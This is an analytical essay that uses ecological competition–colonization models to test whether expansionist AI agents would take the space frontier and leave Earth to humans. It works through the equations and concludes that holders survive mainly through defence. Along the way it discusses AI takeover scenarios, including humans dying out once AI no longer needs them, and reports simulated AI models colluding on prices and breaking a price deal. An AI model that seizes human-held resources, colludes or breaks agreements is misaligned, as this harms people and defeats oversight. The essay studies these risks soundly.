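# Would expansionist AI agents move to new resources and leave settled Earth to others? The competition–colonization trade-off as an argument

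## The expectation and the four premises it needs

Some people who write about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect humans and AI agents to divide territory peacefully. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. These writers reason that space is large and nearly all of its energy and matter goes unused, so agents that seek growth will go there and leave Earth alone. The same reasoning applies to nearer resources, such as undeveloped energy and markets that nobody serves yet. Ecologists have a similar theory, the competition–colonization trade-off, in which a species that reaches empty habitat quickly can persist beside a stronger competitor that holds the occupied habitat. If the same trade-off held between AI agents and humans, the expected division would rest on a mechanism as well as on the amount of unused space.

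The physicist Frank Tipler states the expectation most plainly in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015): "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back." He argued that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs would have the whole universe to expand into. He compared Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans began and which almost all of them left. But millions of people live in the Rift Valley today, so the comparison also suggests that some AIs might stay on Earth.

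Others argue that space offers more energy or suits machines better. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a speech that TelecomTV reported in *Moonshot* (2017), said that most resources lie outside the "thin film of biosphere" and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Techno-Science's *An AI civilization might prefer to leave Earth* points out that water and oxygen corrode metal and that the Moon has no rain or storms, but it also lists Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere as useful shields against radiation. Long before today's AI, Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, forecast growth-seeking machines on a space frontier, with laws and taxes keeping Earth tame. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that the solar system's size would make Earth safe in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute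 (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI.

### The trade-off in a forest

When an old tree falls in a forest, sunlight reaches the ground, and weeds cover the gap within a season or so because they make many light seeds, some of which land nearly everywhere. Tree seedlings come later and grow more slowly, but in time they overtop the weeds and shade them out. This eventually happens in every gap, yet the forest never runs out of weeds, because they scatter seed before the shade closes over them and some of it lands where another tree has fallen.

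Each gap is a patch, a unit of habitat or resource that one occupant can hold. The forest is a metacommunity, a set of local communities of competing species linked by movement between patches (here, the movement of seeds). The colonization rate, *c*, is how fast an occupied patch gives rise to new occupied patches when empty ones are available. The vacancy rate, *m*, is how fast occupied patches become empty through death, disturbance or departure.

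The trade-off is that species better at reaching empty patches are worse at taking or holding occupied ones. A plant has only so much food to put into seeds, so it can make many small ones, which reach more places, or fewer large ones, which give each seedling a better start against its neighbours. If weeds also won in the shade, or if tree seeds also arrived first, only one of the two would survive. In the ecologist David Tilman's model, the weaker competitor persists if it colonizes sufficiently faster than the stronger ones, given equal death rates. *Increased aridity drives post‐fire recovery of Mediterranean forests towards open shrublands* applies this model to plants from oak down to grass.

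Coexistence depends heavily on what happens when a newcomer reaches an occupied patch. Displacement means that a stronger competitor takes the patch from a weaker one that still occupies it, as the trees do to the weeds. Preemption means that the first occupant keeps the patch until it becomes vacant, whoever arrives later. Early models assumed immediate displacement. Later ones more realistically let newcomers compete only for sites whose adult occupant had died. In these later models, according to *Testing the competition-colonization trade-off and its correlations with functional trait variations*, stable coexistence also requires the environment to vary across places or over time, because dividing up space is not enough.

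Some forest plants live roughly this way. *Canopy disturbance and gap partitioning promote the persistence of a pioneer tree* describes a birch in China's Qinling Mountains that persists in mature forest even though its seedlings do badly under a closed canopy. It can do so because old birches live a long time and open gaps when they fall. But the size of a gap also affects which species' seedlings grow there, so the trade-off may not be the whole explanation.

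### Which agents, and which frontier

An expansionist agent is an AI agent whose goals always favour having more resources. A bounded agent is one that can meet its goals with a limited amount. The distinction depends on the agent's goals, not its intelligence. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly distinguishes open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limit in time or space, from closed-ended ones such as "have fun tonight". Measures of success can also be bounded or unbounded. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives the examples of an exam with a hundred marks, where a student who is already doing well has less left to gain, and transactions per second, which has no maximum.

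An agent that runs vending machines, cares only about its bank balance, and is free to open new sites with no end date would fit the definition of an expansionist agent. Something close to it exists in simulation. In a test from the company Andon Labs, an AI model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end, and higher is always better, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A scoring rule that applies for one simulated year does not make the model expansionist in the rest of its work.

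Yudkowsky describes a bounded agent, an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He mentions it only to say that its developer would call it a failure and build another. This is a claim about which agents companies will choose to make. If they made no bounded ones, humans would be the only party on the settled side.

The frontier is whatever usable resources nobody yet holds, and space is the obvious example. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, gives the power of sunlight in orbit as a continuous 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Asteroids and the Moon also have metals and silicon.

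The second kind is unclaimed energy, some of which is on Earth. Solar panels do best on flat, dry, sunny land such as the Sahara or the Atacama, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the ice-free land surface is bad for panels and decent for humans. But even thinly populated deserts have inhabitants, and states claim them.

The rest of the frontier consists of new markets, which are also hard to separate from settled ground. Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, and within about a year the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Agents can clearly enter markets, but those markets already have plenty of suppliers, so the agents are moving into occupied ground at least as much as onto the frontier.

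All other resources are settled, meaning that humans or bounded agents already hold and use them. A holder is whoever occupies a settled resource.

### Who plays the weeds

In the AI version, expansionist agents correspond to the weeds, which survive by colonizing new patches quickly. Humans and bounded agents are the trees, which spread slowly and are hard to dislodge.

The AI argument reverses the ecologists' question. Ecologists built the theory to explain how weeds survive, and they assumed that trees win every contest for a patch. In the AI case, the worry is about humans and bounded agents, who correspond to the trees. The argument therefore most needs to establish that they are the stronger side wherever they have settled, which the ecological theory assumes of trees from the start.

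Bardi reverses the roles. In his analogy, AIs are the trees, stronger than humans in any direct contest, and humans are the grass that survives above the treeline because trees cannot grow there. Habitat separates the two, with no trade-off between spreading and fighting, because the stronger side stays away from ground that does not suit it. In his account, AIs would still mine whatever minerals humans have left in the ground, and humans would live on in a mineral-poor world, with less technology and in smaller numbers.

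### The four premises

For the forest pattern to carry over to AI, four things have to be true:

1. Trade-off: the agents that expand fastest are worse at taking settled resources.
2. Margin: the frontier pays them better than taking what others hold.
3. Defence: holders can keep what they have.
4. Duration: the frontier stays open.

A plant faces the trade-off because both abilities draw on the same limited resources. It is unclear whether an AI agent faces a similar limit. Skill at planning and engineering would help it both build a mine on an asteroid and take over a power station, and copying software costs little however capable the software is. But hardware and money are finite, and whatever an agent spends on rockets it cannot spend on a contest for land. Mathematical models can show how strong the trade-off must be for both sides to persist, but not whether it exists. For that, ecologists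 have to measure organisms. *Evidence from Individual Inference for High-Dimensional Coexistence*, which draws on long-term work with forest trees, concludes that such trade-offs almost surely help coexistence where they occur but are frequently missing. Studies of organisms can show what sort of limit produces the trade-off, but finding out whether AI agents face such a limit requires studying AI agents, perhaps with some help from the record of firms, which also have to divide a budget between opening markets and fighting over old ones.

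Economists use "margin" to mean what one more unit of effort or money would bring. This premise requires the next unit of effort to earn more on the frontier than on settled resources, after the costs of each, including the cost of a fight. A rich frontier does not guarantee this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the value of a resource depends on the alternatives and on what it costs to get and use. It also sets out a small formal result. If every plan an agent could already follow stays open, at the same value and no extra cost, then adding plans cannot lower the value of the best one available, though it may not raise it.

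Opening up space therefore adds to an agent's options without removing Earth, and an agent with enough capacity might take both. For it to leave Earth to others, something has to force a choice between them, so the relevant evidence concerns launch costs, the price of land and power, and the likely losses in a conflict. Cost figures show how the two options compare today and may mislead about how they will compare later. Decision theory, the formal study of what an agent with given goals should choose, can show what follows from an open-ended goal, but only once that goal is assumed.

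Holders might keep what they have by law, by force, or because the agents need them. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, financial economists at MIT, model the last case in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). In their model, a family of AI systems can spend resources on helping humans or on copying itself. Systems in one family share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable many at once, and humans can choose to restore the ones that helped them. Helping humans therefore works as insurance. The incentive to help weakens if humans reward the wrong systems or if the systems learn to restore themselves. Under the model's assumptions, AI never drives the human population to zero as long as it cannot restore itself, because AI declines when the human population shrinks, but humans can die out once AI can grow without their help.

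A model like this identifies a condition to watch but does not measure how close present systems are to meeting it. Experiments on established organisms facing newcomers, and the history of peoples whose land others colonized, can show how often residents kept their territory and which advantages decided the outcome, though both sides in the historical cases were human.

The forest differs most from space in how long new openings keep appearing. Trees keep falling, so gaps keep opening at the vacancy rate *m*. An asteroid stays taken until its occupant fails or leaves, so the frontier in space behaves more like a stock that runs down. How quickly it runs down depends on how fast the population grows. A population of machines that doubled every year would multiply about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. Physical calculations can set limits on how long the room lasts,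 but they are only as reliable as the travel speed and doubling rate they assume.

Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two foraging species that grew at different rates and shared one replenishing resource. He found only narrow zones in which both might persist. The simulation gave him precise control over the environment and the foragers' movements, but it didn't include law or bargaining, which a contest between humans and AI agents might well involve.

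How strongly each premise must hold depends on the others. Very strong defence could make up for a frontier that offers poor returns or fills up, and little defence would be needed if the frontier always offered good returns.

No experiment tests the whole expectation. Such a test would need expansionist agents with a real frontier within reach and holders with something to lose, and it would have to run until the frontier began to fill. Researchers can test only parts of it. In a recent Andon Labs simulation, which Vending Times covered in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), several AI models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. They began to coordinate prices, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The simulation shows how current models behaved when they shared a market, but not whether any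 of them would have moved to an empty street.

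## Mathematical models of colonizers and competitors

The ecologist Richard Levins published the simplest model of this kind in 1969. It has one species and a great many identical patches, and it ignores how many individuals live in each of them. It follows only *p*, the fraction of patches that the species occupies. Each occupied patch sends out colonists at the colonization rate *c*. A colonist founds a new population only if it lands on an empty patch, which happens with probability *1 − p*. Meanwhile, occupied patches become empty at the vacancy rate *m*, so

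*dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − mp*

where *dp/dt* is how fast the fraction changes. It stops changing when *c(1 − p) = m*, which means *p = 1 − m/c*. A species with a colonization rate of 0.2 and a vacancy rate of 0.1 per year settles at half the patches. It never fills the rest, however long it has, because its patches empty as fast as its colonists replace them.

Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, pointed out that these empty patches could let two species coexist even if every patch were the same. They wanted to explain why several rare predatory ants in Colorado overlapped less in their microhabitats than expected. This suggested competition, yet rare species should hardly ever meet. In their model, each species could make the other die out faster in patches they shared, or make it harder for the other to settle there. A species in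 only 1 percent of patches could keep out another that would otherwise have held 1 percent, if it roughly doubled the newcomer's rate of local extinction. But neither species ranked above the other or took over its patches immediately on arrival.

In the ecologist Alan Hastings's 1980 version of the model, the stronger species displaces the weaker one wherever its colonists land, and the weaker one can settle only on empty patches. Tilman (1994), in *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats*, extended this to any number of species. He wanted to explain the diversity of the prairie at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. According to *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, a textbook chapter, soil nitrogen was the only resource for which the main grasses competed strongly, so the two best competitors, little bluestem and big bluestem, should have driven out everything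 else. But the plots they dominated were also the most diverse, and weaker competitors reached abandoned fields sooner.

Tilman numbered the species from the strongest competitor down. For species *i*, with the same vacancy rate for everyone, the equation is

*dpᵢ/dt = cᵢpᵢ(1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − pᵢ) − mpᵢ − (c₁p₁ + … + cᵢ₋₁pᵢ₋₁)pᵢ*

The part that starts with *cᵢpᵢ* is colonization. Species *i* can settle any patch that neither its own kind nor a stronger competitor holds, including patches held by weaker species, which it displaces at once. Its patches become vacant at the rate *mpᵢ*. The last bracket adds up the colonists of all the stronger species, and multiplying it by *pᵢ* gives the rate at which they land on patches of species *i* and displace it. Species weaker than *i* do not appear in the equation, so the strongest competitor holds as many patches as it would alone.

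### Two species, step by step

With two species the equations shrink to

*dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁*

*dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂*

Species 1, the stronger competitor, follows Levins's original equation and settles at *p₁ = 1 − m/c₁*. For species 2, set the change to zero and divide by *p₂*, which leaves

*c₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) = m + c₁p₁*

The left side is the rate at which each of its patches founds new ones, and the right side is the rate at which it loses each patch. Since *c₁p₁ = c₁ − m*, the losses add up to exactly *c₁*. And since *1 − p₁ = m/c₁*, the equation becomes *c₂(m/c₁ − p₂) = c₁*, so

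*p₂ = m/c₁ − c₁/c₂*

This is above zero only if *c₂ > c₁²/m*.

Following a single patch gives the same condition. The weaker species loses each patch at the rate *c₁*, so it keeps one for *1/c₁* years on average and sends out *c₂/c₁* colonists in that time. While the weaker species is rare, a fraction *m/c₁* of these colonists land on patches that the stronger species doesn't hold. It therefore gains *c₂m/c₁²* new patches from each patch before losing it, and it persists if that number is greater than one.

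If *m* = 0.1, *c₁* = 0.2 and *c₂* = 0.8, the competitor holds 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50 percent, of the patches. The colonizer persists because its rate of 0.8 exceeds the threshold of 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4. It holds 0.5 − 0.25, or 25 percent, of the patches, and the remaining 25 percent are empty.

In a landscape of 100 patches, the competitor's 50 patches send out 10 colonists in one year. Five land on patches that their own species already holds and have no effect, 2.5 land on empty patches, and 2.5 displace the colonizer. The competitor therefore gains 5 patches, which equals the 5 it loses to vacancy. The colonizer's 25 patches send out 20 colonists, but only 5 land on empty patches. The colonizer loses 2.5 patches to vacancy and 2.5 to displacement, so its total also stays the same.

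So "coexistence" here means that each species always lives somewhere, not that it keeps any particular place. The competitor holds a patch for ten years on average and the colonizer for five. This kind of coexistence is good enough for weeds, but humans would presumably care which patch they lost. The textbook chapter notes that ecologists often don't specify what counts as a site, which might be a few square centimetres of soil or a whole field. The choice matters a great deal for AI. If a patch is a power site or a market, humans hold a huge number and could lose some and gain others. If a patch is a planet, they hold only one, and we can't use an average over many patches to predict what happens to it.

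### Why the colonizer depends on vacancies

Changing the vacancy rate, while leaving both colonization rates as they were, gives the following results:

| Vacancy rate *m* | Rate the colonizer needs | Competitor's share | Colonizer's share at *c₂* = 0.8 | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 95% | 0 | 5% |
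| 0.001 | 40 | 99.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

Halving the vacancy rate *m* from 0.1 to 0.05 eliminates the colonizer, even though a quarter of the patches are still empty. To survive, the colonizer needs a colonization rate above *c₁²/m*, which grows without limit as occupants leave less often and *m* approaches zero.

This is a problem for the idea that fast expanders can live on a frontier. The model has a fixed number of patches, and once the populations stabilize, every empty patch was previously occupied. If no tree in a forest ever fell, the weeds would die out, however large the forest was.

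In an untouched landscape with *m* = 0.1, the colonizer at first doubles about once a year and the competitor about once every seven years, so the colonizer takes most of the patches before the competitor has spread far. With *m* = 0.01, the colonizer spreads even faster at first, but the competitor eventually displaces it everywhere. Someone watching only the first few years could not tell whether the colonizer would persist. If AI agents ever rush into space while humans stay at home, the rush alone won't show that the arrangement is stable.

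Even the strongest competitor has to spread to survive. If its colonization rate *c₁* falls below the vacancy rate *m*, it loses patches faster than it replaces them and dies out even if nobody attacks it. People who expect a peaceful division instead imagine humans who stay on a planet they never vacate. The equations can represent this by setting the holders' colonization and vacancy rates to zero and keeping the rule that nobody can displace them. The holders then keep exactly what they started with while the expansionist agents fill everything else. But they survive only because nobody can displace them, regardless of how fast the agents spread, so the argument depends entirely on the defence premise.

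### When the faster side is also the stronger

Now suppose that the fast species wins every contest, instead of the slow one as before. The expansionist agent has a colonization rate of 0.8 and the holder still has 0.2, with *m* = 0.1 for both. The expander is now species 1, and its share levels off at 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 87.5 percent of the patches. To persist beside it, the holder would need a colonization rate above 0.8²/0.1, or 6.4, which is 32 times its actual rate. Once the expander holds 87.5 percent, each of the holder's patches founds only about 0.03 new ones before the expander takes it or it becomes vacant. The holder's share then halves repeatedly, each time in less than a year.

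The holder also fails with other values of *c₁* and *m*. Any expander that can survive at all has a colonization rate *c₁* greater than *m*, so *c₁/m* is greater than one. A weaker competitor needs a rate of *c₁²/m*, which is *c₁* multiplied by *c₁/m* and is therefore always higher than the expander's own rate. A holder that is weaker in a contest and spreads no faster than the expander can never reach that rate.

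If the two sides are equally strong, so that neither can displace the other, the faster one still wins because it fills more of the patches that become vacant, though this takes longer. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) gives the general rule that, without displacement, two species coexist only if their rates balance exactly. So the holder loses if the expander is at least as good at both competing and colonizing, and better at one of them. If they tie exactly on both, the equations let the two sides keep any split they start with, but nothing restores that split if chance changes it.

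The model so far assumes that everyone's patches become vacant equally often, which may be unfair to holders. Humans have stayed on Earth for a long time, while a new mining colony might fail in its first year. With separate vacancy rates, the weaker side needs a colonization rate above *c₁(c₁ + m₂ − m₁)/m₁*. If the holder never abandons a patch (*m₂* = 0), the required rate drops only from 6.4 to 5.6, because displacement caused nearly all of the holder's losses anyway. The holder would benefit much more if the expander's sites failed often. If the expander's patches became vacant at a rate above 0.64 per year, up from 0.1, a holder that never left could persist while spreading at 0.2. This would also be a trade-off, but between speed and durability. It would require expansionist agents that are very bad at keeping their own sites running, and those don't sound much like the agents people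 worry about.

Introduced species are a real example of the reversed ranking. A plant brought from another continent did not evolve alongside its new neighbours, and it may be better than all of them at both spreading and competing. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* applies Tilman's equations to this case, adding a term for seeds or young that keep arriving from outside, and finds that such a species can drive native species extinct. AI agents likewise did not evolve beside humans under shared limits, so the trade-offs that hold among long-established neighbours are weak evidence about them.

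The reversal is the main test of the trade-off premise, and within this model the argument needs that premise. A holder that loses contests can survive only if it colonizes more than *c₁/m* times as fast as the expander. In the example, humans would have to spread more than eight times as fast as the AI agents.

The size of the universe does not help either. Tipler and Schmidhuber both rely on the amount of room and energy beyond Earth. But *p₁* and *p₂* are fractions, and the condition for persistence does not depend on the total number of patches. A bigger landscape takes longer to fill but reaches the same end point.

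Tilman's model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that colonists, like seeds, cannot choose where to land. They fall on occupied and empty patches alike, so a strong expander displaces occupants simply by spreading. An AI agent could look first and send its machines only to empty sites. Whether it would do so depends on how much it would gain from each kind of site, and the equations do not represent that choice.

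### Niche shadows and random species pools

In the first worked example, a weaker species needed a colonization rate above 0.4 to persist beside a competitor with a rate of 0.2. Any weaker species with a rate between 0.2 and 0.4 dies out. Ecologists call this range the competitor's niche shadow. The shadow is an example of limiting similarity, the idea that species can coexist only if they differ by some minimum amount.

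With more species, each survivor casts a shadow of its own. Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, give a short rule for finding them. If *ℓᵢ* is the rate that everyone weaker than species *i* must exceed, then

*ℓᵢ = cᵢ²/ℓᵢ₋₁*, starting from *ℓ₀ = m*

The competitor's colonization rate is 0.2, so its shadow ends at 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, as before. The colonizer's rate is 0.8, so its shadow ends at 0.64/0.4 = 1.6, and a third species would have to colonize at more than 1.6. If the colonizer's rate were only 0.5, its shadow would end at 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, much closer to its own rate. A species whose rate is only just past the end of the previous shadow holds few patches (10 percent in this case) and so blocks fewer others.

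The more species there are, the faster the weakest must colonize. In the textbook chapter's example of five prairie species, the strongest holds 20 percent of the habitat and each weaker one holds 20 percent of whatever the stronger ones leave. This pattern requires each species to colonize about 1.56 times as fast as the one ranked just above it, so the weakest colonizes about six times as fast as the strongest.

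Miller and colleagues found that, on average, about half the species in a random collection persist, whatever the size of the pool, although the argument so far suggests that coexistence needs careful spacing and that most would fail. They drew colonization rates at random, ranked the species so that the slowest colonizer was the best competitor and the fastest was the worst, and worked out which ones persisted. They tested pools of two species up to more than a thousand, with four quite different distributions of rates and 100,000 random draws for each combination.

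A larger pool has more survivors, but they are packed more closely, so each excludes species over a shorter range. These effects cancel out, and on average each surviving species excludes one other. The survivors are more evenly spaced than a random selection because the dynamics remove species that sit too close behind a stronger competitor. It remains very unlikely that every species survives. When rates are uniformly distributed, the chance that all *n* species persist is approximately 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 512 for ten species.

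The order in which a given set of species arrives does not affect which of them persist. When Miller and colleagues let species from a fixed pool invade one at a time, with repeated attempts, the community eventually had the same members as when all the species started together. Diversity built up much more slowly when each newcomer had only one chance, a case that Robert May and Martin Nowak had studied for strains of a disease competing for hosts. But arriving first did not protect a weaker competitor in either case. Under these rules, humans' long residence on Earth would give them no advantage, though it could give them a large one under preemption.

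The survival of half the pool isn't good news for holders, because it depends on the ranking step. Miller and colleagues always made the slowest species the best competitor, so no pool could contain a species that was both fast and strong. They write that their result "does rely fundamentally on the existence of a strict CC [competition–colonization] trade-off".

If that step were left out and competitive rank had nothing to do with speed, a species would have to be faster than every stronger competitor in the pool to persist. In a pool of a thousand species, on average at most about seven or eight would persist, compared with about five hundred under the trade-off.

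One might hope to settle the question by looking at who lives where. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, show why this fails. They ran the model backwards, starting from the share of patches that each species holds and solving for the colonization rates that would produce it. With the same vacancy rate for all, the answer is

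*cᵢ = m / [(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁)(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ)]*

This formula gives colonization rates that fit any set of shares that leaves some patches empty, whatever competitive ranking we assume. In the earlier split, one species holds 50 percent of the patches and another holds 25 percent. If the more common species is the better competitor, its rate is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8. If the rarer species is the better competitor, rates of about 0.13 for it and 0.53 for the other produce exactly the same split. In both cases the weaker competitor must be the faster colonizer, because the formula always gives higher rates to species lower in the ranking.

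A map with AI agents in the asteroid belt and humans on Earth would fit the trade-off, but so would any other map with some empty patches. Testing whether the trade-off exists requires measuring how fast each side spreads and who wins when they meet. Hastings and colleagues present it as a strength of the theory that no set of abundances rules it out, but this is a weakness for anyone hoping to use the theory as reassurance.

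### Models in which location matters

In Tilman's equations every patch is equally close to every other, but real colonists mostly land near home, and being able to travel far is part of what makes a good colonizer. *Species exclusion and coexistence in a noisy voter model* (Martinez-Garcia, López and Vazquez, 2020) studies a trade-off between how far a species can spread and how well it competes. In a voter model, each site on a grid or line repeatedly copies the state of another site, much as people might pick up opinions from their neighbours. The paper simulates a ring of 100,000 sites, each always occupied by one of two species. Competitors could invade only the two sites next to them but always succeeded, while dispersers could invade any site but succeeded only with probability *g*.

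One species always took over the whole ring. If *g* was below about 0.3, the competitors won from any starting point. Above that, the outcome depended on each species' starting share. When the two started in equal numbers, the dispersers were more likely to win if *g* was above about 0.64. A two-dimensional grid gave the same pattern with a different threshold. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues add that three earlier studies of related voter models also found no stable coexistence.

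Here, a trade-off between reach and strength doesn't keep both sides alive, probably because no site is ever empty. However far a disperser travels, it never arrives before the competition. This resembles the bottom of the table above, where *m* is close to zero and speed stops helping.

Coexistence appeared only when the simulation included immigration, which occasionally replaced a random individual with a member of the other species. Even a little immigration kept both species present, but the balance between them could shift suddenly. With *g* at 0.75, in a ring that starts full of competitors, the approximate equations show the competitors' share dropping from about 76 percent to about 34 percent as immigration passes a critical level. Reducing immigration again does not restore their earlier share. Immigration also requires a place outside the contested area from which the losing side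 can keep arriving. A meadow has other meadows around it to supply immigrants, but humans who had lost Earth would have no such reserve unless they had already settled somewhere else.

Adding geography to a model can allow more species to coexist. Buttel, Durrett and Levin (2002), in *Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments*, simulated 160,000 sites that could be empty, with roughly one migrant of a random type arriving per generation. All species colonized equally fast, but better competitors died sooner. When offspring could land anywhere, about 45 species were present at a time. There were about 100 when offspring could land only within a five-by-five block around the parent, and about 120 when they could reach only the four nearest sites. Short-range movement keeps species apart, so better competitors encounter weaker ones less often.

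Part of that diversity comes from the steady supply of new types, since the totals reflect a balance between arrivals and extinctions. Buttel and colleagues also say that the older result, that any number of species can coexist, is an artefact of assuming a perfect ranking, constant rates and instant takeover, in equations that apply strictly only to infinitely many patches. With a finite number of sites, a species whose predicted share is less than one site cannot exist. In their simulations, the species that dies sooner wins every contest, so these models also leave out the competitor that is better at everything.

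## What changes when occupants cannot be displaced or habitat is lost

Tilman's model assumes that a better competitor displaces an occupant as soon as it arrives. Some grasses come close to this, because their seedlings can live on soil nutrients too scarce for their established neighbours. But an acorn that lands under a mature birch usually dies in the shade, and another acorn gets a chance to grow when the birch falls.

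Yu and Wilson (2001) made this the main objection to the theory in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*. They assumed full preemption, meaning that young plants compete only for vacated sites, and found that the trade-off alone was no longer enough for two species to coexist.

The equations show why. With full preemption, each species follows

*dpᵢ/dt = cᵢpᵢ(1 − P) − mᵢpᵢ*

where *P* is the share of patches that all species hold together. Species 1 holds steady when the empty share, *1 − P*, equals *m₁/c₁*, and species 2 holds steady when it equals *m₂/c₂*. There is only one empty share, so both can hold steady only if the two ratios are the same. Otherwise, the species that needs less empty space keeps filling patches until the other can no longer replace its losses. Edwards and Schreiber (2010), in *Preemption of space can lead to intransitive coexistence of competitors*, express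 the rule through *c/m*, the number of patches that one occupant's offspring would take over its lifetime in an empty landscape. The species with the higher number excludes the other, and strength in a fight appears nowhere in the formula.

Competitive strength does not affect the outcome partly because the equations are so simple. *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants* (Kisdi and Geritz, 2003) explains that colonists in these equations arrive one at a time and become adults at once, so two seedlings never meet. The paper's own model uses yearly steps. Seeds fall at random, several may land on the same vacant site, and the stronger species wins any site where it has at least one seed. The weaker species lives on the vacant sites that the stronger one misses. If 90 percent of adults of both species survive each year and each adult of the stronger species produces one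 viable seed a year, the weaker species persists if each of its adults produces more than about 1.66.

So coexistence without displacement is possible, but it needs chance to leave some vacant sites without seeds from the stronger species. If seeds are so plentiful that every vacant site receives both kinds, the stronger species takes all the sites. The result is also much weaker if the stronger seedling wins only most of the time.

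Yu and Wilson's remedy was instead to let the density of patches vary from place to place. A species with many short-range seeds does best where openings are close together, while a species with fewer seeds that travel further does best where they are far apart, because it can reach openings that the first one misses. Patches are dense on Earth and sparse in space, but this would leave Earth to humans and space to AI agents only if humans produced more local colonists than the agents did, and it isn't obvious that they would.

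### Partial preemption

Real occupants can often resist some attempts to displace them but not all. In *Coexistence in a metacommunity* (2006), Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues replied to the objection with a model in which only some attempts to take an occupied patch succeed. They also dropped the perfect ranking, so the stronger species wins more often but not every time.

Imperfect rankings made coexistence less likely and introduced a minimum colonization rate below which no species could coexist. To the researchers' surprise, partial preemption made coexistence more likely when species were good enough at colonizing and when the ranking was imperfect.

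The two species from the earlier example show how some preemption can help the colonizer. The competitor has a colonization rate of 0.2, and both species have a vacancy rate of 0.1. Suppose the colonizer's colonization rate is only 0.35. This is inside the competitor's niche shadow, so the colonizer dies out if every takeover attempt succeeds. Now let only a share *s* of the competitor's attempts succeed and, for simplicity, keep the ranking perfect.

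When the colonizer is rare, the competitor holds half the patches. Each colonizer patch founds 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 new ones a year and faces a yearly risk of 0.1 from vacancy plus 0.1 × *s* from takeover, so the colonizer can grow if *s* is below 75 percent. When the competitor is rare, only 29 percent of patches are empty, and it must take over some occupied patches to survive, which it can do if *s* is above 30 percent. Both species therefore persist when between 30 and 75 percent of takeover attempts succeed. Below that range only the colonizer persists, and above it only the competitor does.

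Calcagno and colleagues call the lower limit a limit to dissimilarity. A strong species that spreads too slowly cannot break into a landscape that a fast one has already filled. This is a warning for holders, because preemption protects every occupant, including expansionist agents. If those agents fill the asteroid belt first, the preemption that protects humans' own homes will also keep humans from settling the belt later.

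How much preemption helps coexistence on average depends on which species a modeller considers. Adler (2006), in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, drew pairs of species at random and found that 28.4 percent could coexist when he cut the chance of a takeover to a tenth, compared with 11.5 percent when takeovers were at full strength. He added that a method favouring slow colonizers would reverse the result. In a rejoinder printed with the commentary, Calcagno and colleagues agreed that nobody knows how colonization rates vary in natural communities. Even so, *Coexistence of species via a trade-off between colonization and competitive abilities* (Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues, 2007) describes coexistence as quite robust to moderate preemption and moderately imperfect rankings.

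Their model still contains the trade-off in a softer form. According to *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities*, the chance of winning a takeover depends on the difference between the two species' colonization rates, and the slower species has the better odds. The reply to Yu and Wilson therefore does not help an occupant that both colonizes more slowly and competes less well. If vacancy rates are equal, that occupant loses with or without displacement.

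### How long a holder lasts when nobody can evict it

Secure property rights, courts and physical defences all act like preemption. Anyone who wants an occupied house or power station has to wait until its owner leaves or sells. The next question is whether, and how much, this strongest form of the defence premise would help a holder that spreads slowly.

Suppose the expander has a colonization rate of 0.5 a year, the holder has a rate of 0.1, and patches occupied by either become vacant at a rate of 0.02. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI agents. Once the expander holds most of the patches, the share of empty patches settles at 0.02/0.5, or 4 percent.

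A holder with 1,000 patches then loses 20 a year to vacancy. It sends out 100 colonists a year, but 96 arrive at occupied patches and fail, so it gains only 4. Its holdings shrink by 1.6 percent a year and halve in about 43 years. Preemption slows this loss but doesn't stop it. Without preemption, the expander could displace the holder at will, and the holdings would halve in less than a year and a half.

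What happens next depends on how often the holder's own patches become vacant:

| Holder's vacancy rate per year | Average time before a patch becomes vacant | Change in holdings per year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | −4.6% | 15 years |
| 2% | 50 years | −1.6% | 43 years |
| 1% | 100 years | −0.6% | 116 years |
| 0.5% | 200 years | −0.1% | about 690 years |
| 0.4% | 250 years | 0 | never |
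| 0.2% | 500 years | +0.2% | never |

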